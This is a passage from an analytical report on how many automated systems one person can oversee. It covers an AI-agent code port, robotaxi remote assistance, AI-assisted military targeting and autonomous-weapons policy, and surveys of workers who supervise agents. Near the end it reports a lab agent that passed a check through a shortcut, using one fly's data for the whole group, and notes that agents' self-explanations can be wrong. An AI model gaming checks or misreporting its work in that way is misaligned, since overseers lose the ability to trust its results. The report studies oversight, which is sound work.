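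The tests had also missed a long series of memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it, which were the reason Sumner wanted to leave Zig. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, but it can't rule them out in sections that programmers mark as "unsafe", and Sumner planned to reduce these sections only later. He relied on AI reviewers to catch the remaining errors. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Sumner gives examples of the errors the reviewers caught, but readers can't tell from these which errors got through.

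The early results look good. In July 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) searched the files of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the Rust version of Bun was already in use on millions of devices. A serious and common fault would probably have become obvious by then, but rare faults or unexploited security weaknesses might not have.

Gergely puts the cost of the port at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and the agents produced 690 million output tokens. Sumner estimated that the job would have taken three engineers a year, or 750 days of work at 250 days each, so the agents used about 920,000 output tokens for each day of work they replaced. That is near the low end of the range of 800,000 to 8 million that Epoch AI derived from software tasks. If Sumner's estimate is right and his colleagues contributed little, each of his 11 days replaced about 68 days of engineering.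 For this job, then, the supply of chips came close to determining how much work could be done.

Gergely thinks a team that wanted to repeat this would need an extremely thorough set of tests, a motivated engineer who knows the software very well, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing the outcome. Many companies have old programs they would like to translate, but fewer have tests good enough to replace a person reading the code. New features are even harder to check because there is no old version to compare them with. At He and colleagues' company, pull requests for features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Agents can write tests for a new feature, but a passing test shows that the feature is right only if someone has first decided what it should do.

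## Records from driverless car and drone fleets

Sumner could leave agents running overnight because tests answered most of the questions a reviewer would otherwise have had to answer. Companies with driverless vehicles let them drive on their own on public roads, and a person gets involved mainly when a vehicle requests help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless trucking company, can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. Aurora was one of seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

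Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, compared with the five to ten drones that Xu and colleagues considered practical for one pilot.

### Why 43 cars per assistant is not a fan-out

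The 3,000 vehicles include cars that are parked, charging or being cleaned. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At an illustrative average speed of 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

Assistants also don't watch the cars between requests. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides in that time, so each ride gets an average of at most about 106 seconds of an assistant's time. The real figure is lower because assistants spend some of those hours waiting for requests. Waymo's letter to Markey also said that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. Calculating a fan-out would also require knowing how performance changes as the number of cars per assistant rises, and Waymo has published nothing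 on that.

The February ratio may be out of date, since the fleet had grown to over 3,800 vehicles by September 2026. It also leaves out most of the people who look after the fleet. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that each Waymo depot has about 70 workers, as many as the remote assistants the company has on duty worldwide. Some of the work falls on people outside the company. A taxi driver would wake a sleeping passenger, but Austin's emergency services received 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Only about 3% of such calls ended with a trip to hospital.

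### How a car gets help

Requests for help normally come from the vehicle's driving software, although Tesla's passengers can also make them. Waymo's system sends each request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant may have to say whether the car is empty or clean, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. Motional's cars stop and send a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

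The driving software then decides whether to act on the advice. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the assistant is then free to help another car.

If nobody answers a vehicle's request for remote help, the vehicle has to handle the situation itself. A Waymo car keeps working on the problem, and if it loses its connection, it looks for a place to pull over. An Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. A Motional car that nobody can help remotely stays where it has stopped, and the company may send someone out to it.

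Cars wait much less when assistants share one pool of requests. Suppose requests arrive at random, take an average of 30 seconds and keep every assistant busy 70% of the time. If each assistant had her own set of cars, a car would wait 70 seconds on average. If 70 assistants shared one pool, only about three in a thousand requests would wait at all.

That advantage disappears when many cars need help for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests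 a minute, so the last of 1,000 simultaneous requests would wait about seven minutes.

The backlog may not have been the only cause. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if assistants deal with each car separately.

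Waymo responded by letting its cars decide more on their own. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and it now sends the cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload. When they have too much to do, it may bring in more staff, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. In the last case, the number of available assistants directly limits the number of robotaxis.

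### What seven companies told Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff, published in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms).

| Company | Remote staff | Delay | Driving licence | Power to move the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | US | Advice only |
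| May Mobility | A "relatively small number" in Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | US | Can suggest or approve manoeuvres |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | US, except a few people with disabilities | Can suggest or approve a path |
| Nuro | US centres | 200 ms | US | Limited advice |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | US, for at least three years | Can drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
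| Waymo | About 70 on duty in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | US or Philippine | Advice; a tool to move a stopped car at 2 mph, never used outside training |
| Zoox | Several US centres | At worst 333 ms | US | Can suggest a path |

Markey's office is concerned that the delay varies. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe when a person only gives advice. Waymo's extra 100 milliseconds for calls to the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to answer. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff can drive the car remotely, but Tesla did not disclose its delay.

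Working conditions and training also vary between companies. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work just under seven hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Training at Motional takes about 60 days. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request and retests them every six months.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help their vehicles. With that number and the average session length, outsiders could estimate interaction time and neglect time and calculate a fan-out. May Mobility replied that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its driving system because the cars resolve most of them unaided. Waymo could address this problem by publishing the number of requests that assistants answer.

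### A wrong answer about a school bus

The companies also assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 casts doubt on that assurance. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

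Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US licence. The lack of one seems an unlikely explanation, since the assistants without US licences work in the Philippines. More generally, the car could not easily check the answer. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist its sensors detect, but it asked about the bus because it might be missing information. The car had correctly stopped, and the human's answer made the outcome worse.

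One incident doesn't show how often assistants give wrong answers, and a rate can't be calculated because the companies refuse to publish the number of sessions. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### How many drones one pilot may fly

No federal standard limits the number of driverless cars per assistant. Senator Edward J. Markey is drafting a bill, but the proposed standards his office lists cover only location, delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). One pilot may not fly several small commercial drones at once without a waiver, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation *UAV/UAS Commercial Operations and Authorizations* (Stack, 2026).

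The number of drones one pilot may operate varies widely. In November 2023, the FAA allowed Percepto, which makes inspection drones, to have one pilot operate up to 30 of them, according to The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023). Percepto had previously needed one pilot per drone. In September 2025, the Las Vegas police received approval for one pilot to oversee up to four drones made by Skydio. Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* reports that the New York Power Authority got a similar approval in January 2026, and that 12 more public safety agencies followed through a faster procedure.

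The gap between 4 and 30 drones may be partly because police drones fly to unpredictable emergencies, while inspection drones can follow planned routes. This can't fully explain the gap, because Skydio also promotes its four-drone system for planned inspections. The FAA grants waivers to individual applicants, so the numbers may also partly reflect what each applicant requested.

These legal maximums don't show that a pilot can supervise that many drones well. In one of Skydio's examples, a pilot sends a second drone to replace one with a low battery. In another, the pilot sends a second drone to a new call while the first flies home by itself. In both cases, the pilot has two drones in the air but needs to think about only one. The FAA can cancel a waiver if unforeseen safety problems arise.

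A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would replace this system for many flights beyond the pilot's sight. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would still judge case by case any proposal to fly several drones. Responsibility for training would shift from individual pilots to companies. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, companies would also have to employ an operations supervisor to oversee overall safety, and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026.

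### What office agents would need to match these ratios

Waymo's assistants can answer in seconds because driving is a narrow task. Most questions are about what is on the road or how to get past it, and a trained person can often see the answer on camera without knowing anything about the trip. An office agent's question about whether to accept a supplier's new terms has to go to someone who knows the contract. That person may take ten minutes to answer, and a shared pool of assistants couldn't do it instead. Some office work, such as matching invoices to orders, is closer to driving, and one person could probably supervise many more agents doing that work.

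High ratios also depend on a safe way to stop. Many office agents can stop more safely than cars, since a coding agent waiting for an answer doesn't block an ambulance. Stopping is less safe when an agent has already changed half the records in a database or sent a payment that nobody can reverse.

The most important difference is how well machines detect their own uncertainty. As in the escalation model, an assistant hears only about the problems that a machine detects. Cars miss some problems too. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator warned companies that some cars had driven through emergency scenes and ignored flares and traffic cones, the Los Angeles Times reports. But office agents seem to be much worse at this, judging by the aquarium errand, where the agent guessed a missing price. Claude Code does stop to ask questions, but often about what the user wants rather than whether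 the work is right.

Waymo also had years to test its cars before it reached this ratio. It began fully driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020, and by February 2026 its cars had driven at least 127 million miles without a driver. Outsiders can count crashes per mile. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers. Many safety experts think a fairer comparison would leave out reckless drivers, and Waymo is the only company that has released enough data for such a study.

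Office agents have no common measure like crashes per mile, and developers often replace the underlying model within months, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Waymo also updates its software, but it can test each version on the same task. An insurer could similarly test each new model on thousands of past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Such testing would be much harder for a consultancy whose agents write a different kind of report every week.

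## Records from military targeting and drone operations

An officer approving an air strike may have as little time as one of Waymo's remote assistants, but must judge whether a building or person is a lawful target, and nobody can reverse a mistake. In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts search drone footage with AI, and commands across the US military now use the software that grew out of it. Armed forces keep most records of such systems secret, so outsiders rely heavily on what officials, contractors and anonymous officers choose to tell them.

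### From detection to approval

The software company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. When its image-recognition models find a possible target, the system draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The user can then compare the available aircraft or missiles and order a strike in the same program. The table combines this description with the sequence of steps in Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army developed the system.

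| Step | What AI speeds up | What waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Find, identify and locate | Marking objects in images and combining data from different sensors | An analyst validates the labels |
| Check that the target is lawful, and rank it | Gathering the relevant information | The commander decides, normally with a lawyer's advice |
| Choose a weapon | Ranking the available units by distance, fuel and time to strike | An operator chooses |
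| Approve and fire | Carrying the request up the chain of command and the order to the firing unit | Someone with the authority to strike approves |
| Assess the damage | Supplying new images | An analyst judges the result |

AI saves the most time on work that comes before human approval. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In 2022, the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year. Without AI, most of those images would go unsearched.

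But as the other steps get faster, approval accounts for a larger share of the delay. If the other steps take an hour and approval takes five minutes, approval is 8% of the total. If AI cuts the other steps to one minute, the same five minutes become 83% of the total, and the commander looks like the obstacle even though the decision is no easier.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the American targeting cell during the 2003 Iraq war. That cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

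Probasco and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The study doesn't define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate, and it leaves out details of the system because the military is still using it. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, so the cell could not kill a civilian by mistake. Company engineers also worked alongside the soldiers, and the figure of 20 may not include them. The comparison is good evidence that software can do much of the work of passing information between people, but not that one person can judge a hundred times as many strikes.

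Cukor's estimate is another reason for caution. If the 2003 cell also spent 97% of its time gathering data, software that removed all of that work would still leave about 60 people's worth of analysis. Each person in a cell of 20 would have to work three times as fast, or the cell would have to do less analysis.

Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who made all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. The Army already takes less than a minute to send a target's details to the unit that will fire, a general said in 2024, according to C4ISRNET. That doesn't include the time someone takes to decide.

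### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system existed. That baseline is doubtful because the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, claimed only to have doubled the scale of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026), and that attack took place long before Maven.

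A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can review targets at once and planners presumably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. Neither has published an approval time per target.

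After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system can process 5,000 targets a day with language models and about 1,000 without them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The table shows the calculated number of reviewers that different standards would require if each person reviews targets for eight hours a day.

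| Time per target | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 21 | 104 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 125 | 625 |

At the pace of the later campaign, 50 trained reviewers would be enough to give every target an hour of review. The US military could surely afford that many, so a shortage of analysts doesn't force it to review targets in seconds. But fewer people have the authority to approve a strike. If all 400 targets had to go to one commander, he would have little more than a minute for each.

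The system could also process about ten times as many targets as American forces struck. Processing a target is not the same as recommending a strike on it, but the gap suggests that something other than the speed of targeting limited the number of strikes by then. The limit may have been the number of available aircraft and missiles, or the number of targets worth striking.

CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its evidence is mostly about speed. Manson, however, describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one soldier's experience, but it fits the findings of experiments on automation bias.

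*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier case, the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said the men were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge during the raid whether the people in it were a threat.

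Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose after that, and he found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven, and it stepped up its air campaign in Somalia in those years, so the increase may have had little to do with AI.

Some targeting experts think more automation could prevent mistakes. In the Iran war, a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. It is not publicly known whether AI contributed to the choice of target. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal for software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Reviewers would then spend time only on targets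 with discrepancies. Because buildings don't move, taking a few more minutes to check them would usually do little harm.

### Twenty seconds per target

In a 2021 book, an Israeli officer argued for a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war, removing what he called a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. *+972 Magazine* identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, according to AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024).

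In April 2024, *+972* and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants and potential targets. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who alleged that early in the war, officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. The report put Lavender's error rate at 10%.

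The Israeli military replied that the computer's data are only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It has not published records of its reviews, so outsiders can't verify the 20-second figure or the error rate.

If the allegation is true, one officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 30,000 names in 21 working days, compared with about 15 years at an hour each. The bottleneck would have disappeared mainly because the officers stopped doing most of the checking.

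The two sides' accounts are more compatible than they seem. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds makes the decision in the sense that the strike would not happen without him. He has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but he may know too little to have real authority.

Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 men, and 100 of them were not militants. An officer who checked only that each target was male would approve all 100, even if he had a full minute for each one. Approval is no longer a judgment when nothing the reviewer looks at could reveal the kind of error the system makes. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm that a tank in a clear image is a tank, but it is not enough to work out from someone's phone records and contacts whether he belongs to an armed group.

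An army could test for this by comparing how often its officers reject targets with how often the system is wrong. If a system is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and officers reject only one, they let through at least nine errors. The army would need to audit a sample thoroughly to know the true error rate, or it could plant false targets in exercises.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses raised similar concerns about American forces. They said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

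### What American policy requires

U.S. policy doesn't specify how thorough a review must be. The main document is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

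The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized it for keeping the ambiguous wording of its predecessor, and the Arms Control Association notes that neither version defines "appropriate levels". The flexibility has a military purpose, because a sailor has no time to approve each interception when dozens of missiles are approaching a ship. The captain exercises judgment earlier, by deciding when to turn on the automatic defences and what they may shoot at, and the crew can turn them off.

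The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. It exempts some defences of this kind from this requirement if a person supervises them. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected.

The second exemption matters for systems like Maven and Lavender. If an officer accepts a target from an AI-generated list after 20 seconds, a person has selected it, so the missile that hits it can count as semi-autonomous and be exempt from the senior review. The directive's strictest rules are for machines that choose their own targets. It sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for a person who chooses from a machine's list, although the law of war still applies to that choice.

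In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how forces choose targets, without announcing the change. The new version envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would shift humans from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that fast-moving warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI and leaves commanders responsible for the results. In response to Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That response can be consistent with the doctrine, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the Pentagon didn't specify which decisions are critical.

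A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 directive, but it has moved ahead with the organization that would supply such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it two months later, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

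### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit on the military use of its language model, Claude, which American forces used through Maven in the Iran war. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. When it and the Pentagon renegotiated a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked it to permit "any lawful use" and wanted to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

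The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires other contractors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and CSIS describes the results so far as mixed. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

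Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" would have included them, even though the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select targets alone. The dispute was therefore partly about whether a supplier may set a stricter limit than the government does. A supplier's refusal can delay the use of such weapons, because moving another company's model onto classified networks takes a lot of work, but it is unlikely to prevent their use once there are several suppliers.

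Anthropic's condition ruled out weapons that act without a person, but it did not stop Claude from helping to prepare targets for people to approve. If those people approve targets without checking them, the result may not differ much from the autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support.

### China and the United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he has called "morally repugnant". The United States has long opposed a binding ban. China officially supports a ban, but one that would prohibit very little. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on conventional weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal systems that, among other things, operate without human control throughout a mission and that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone that picks its own targets but has a working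 off-switch might fall outside the ban. China would regulate the remaining systems.

China has also warned that American military AI could lead to a "Terminator" world, according to a headline in Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026). Such statements are poor evidence of how much authority Chinese commanders give their machines. The American doctrine cites rivals' advances in AI as a possible reason to adopt autonomous systems, but those advances don't show that a rival has let its systems fire without approval.

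### Does the side that delegates more win?

A force that lets its systems act without approval can respond faster and use more of them at once. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, claims that a system that cuts the time between detection and strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. He sells such a system, but the argument has some merit in drone warfare. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A small attack drone usually needs its own pilot, and jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target. Software that takes over for the last part of the flight overcomes the jamming, but the pilot cannot call off the attack if the link is down.

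Suppose one force has 10,000 drones and requires an officer to approve every strike. Its 200 officers can each approve 12 strikes an hour, so it can carry out 2,400 an hour. A rival has only 3,000 drones, but each makes one strike an hour without approval, for a total of 3,000. The rival carries out more strikes with less than a third as many drones, so a lead in chips or drones would help a force much less if it insisted on approving every strike. If approval prevented every mistake, the rival would still hit more correct targets as long as fewer than a fifth of its strikes hit the wrong thing.

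This advantage applies only when approval limits the number of strikes. In Iran, the United States struck far fewer targets a day than Maven could process, so faster approval would probably not have added many strikes. Delegation helps most when a force has to intercept missiles, hit moving targets or operate drones through jamming, and adds little against fixed targets such as buildings.

The sum also leaves out the possibility that a strike on the wrong target may kill the force's own people, counting it only as a wasted strike. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had very little time, and they accepted the classification and fired. Ten days later, a Patriot shot down an American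 F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended more operator involvement and control. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in that campaign Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system assessed each of those flights once and mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such errors. Even a very accurate system can therefore be dangerous when nearly everything it detects is friendly. The Tornado's crew died even though people had to decide to fire, so requiring approval was not enough without better information or more time.

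Faster forces can also turn a mistake into a war. Suppose a drone fires on a foreign patrol boat because its software has misread a turn as an attack. If the other side's weapons need approval, its officers have time to ask what happened, but if the weapons respond automatically, the two forces may exchange fire several times before anyone with authority hears about the first shot. Security experts from China and the United States have called for limits on military AI, including in nuclear weapons. No war is known to have started this way, so the likelihood is hard to estimate. Both sides have an interest in avoiding such a war, a point often missing from the argument about rivals.

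Finally, commanders may not use the authority that policy allows them to delegate. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, some soldiers at first dismissed AI as useless for artillery but came to rely on it with experience. Operators still switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen, which Probasco regards as justified scepticism. In a war, they might not notice, because a wrong identification may look exactly like a correct one. A commander could then trust the system too much, as the Patriot crews did, or refuse to let it act at all. A force that tested its systems thoroughly before delegating might therefore end up using more of them than a rival that delegated sooner and had to withdraw that authority after the first disaster.

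## Surveys and workplace studies of people who manage agents

Few offices outside software development record how long people spend checking an agent's work, so researchers usually have to ask them or watch them. Surveys are a poor guide to how many agents one person can supervise, because researchers have rarely asked about this directly.

### Fatigue from overseeing AI

The best-known survey, by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, covered 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (*Harvard Business Review*), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) reported that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the question was whether they had ever had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with,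 and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity, so a single episode was enough to answer yes. The question also combines overseeing AI with using it, so the 14% doesn't measure fatigue from oversight alone.

The researchers also looked at oversight separately. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort (a different figure from the 14% with brain fry), 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Rogelberg's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, and the contrasting example is an agent that completes administrative tasks. The comparison is therefore between kinds of work, not numbers of agents. The higher strain under high oversight fits the theory that reading and judging results takes up most of an office supervisor's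 attention.

In a survey described in ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, self-rated productivity rose a lot when people added a second AI tool, rose less with a third and fell with a fourth. The survey counted tools rather than agents, so it doesn't show how many agents a person can supervise. A programmer with ten sessions of Claude Code uses one tool, while someone with a chatbot, a translator, a transcription service and an image generator uses four and may supervise no agents. People with four tools may also rate their productivity lower because their jobs are more complicated, or because they keep trying new tools when none works well.

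All these figures are self-reported. People with brain fry reported 39% more major errors. One of the researchers told theworkforward, in *AI Brain Fry*, that major errors are those that affect safety or change an outcome. But people can only report errors they notice, and tired supervisors may miss more than they think, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells advice on reorganizing work around AI. Bedard proposes that companies redesign jobs and train people to plan and set priorities. The researchers did find less brain fry where managers provided training and support, although those managers may also be better in other ways.

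Fatigue may also come from the amount of work people take on. Rogelberg describes a study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed an American technology firm with 200 employees for eight months. AI tools increased the employees' workloads, blurred the line between work and free time, and led to more burnout. An employer could reduce that kind of fatigue by expecting less output, without changing how many agents each person supervises.

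More cognitive load doesn't necessarily make people dislike the work. BCG's *AI reshaping jobs faster than companies reshaping work* (2026), a larger survey of 11,749 workers in 14 markets, found that 41% of regular AI users reported more cognitive load, but 67% said AI had improved their job satisfaction. Of all respondents, 47% said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself.

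The strain is less common among the people who decide how widely to use AI. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered effects such as stress, mental fatigue and being overwhelmed by AI output. Of the midlevel managers and ordinary staff who used AI, 47% had experienced at least one, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Executives who judge from their own experience could therefore assign people more agents than they can comfortably supervise.

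### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

Surveys don't show what people do when they check an agent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. A team in the lab tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it before it starts.

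One task shows why auditing is necessary. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. It passed only because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, which put the answer within the allowed margin. The team didn't discover the shortcut until it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

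Auditing agents takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a system of five agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read it, and so could audit 16 such answers in an eight-hour day. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

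Monitoring takes less time if the supervisor knows what to look for. In another task, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of both and could see at a glance whether the two lines rose and fell in opposite phase. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

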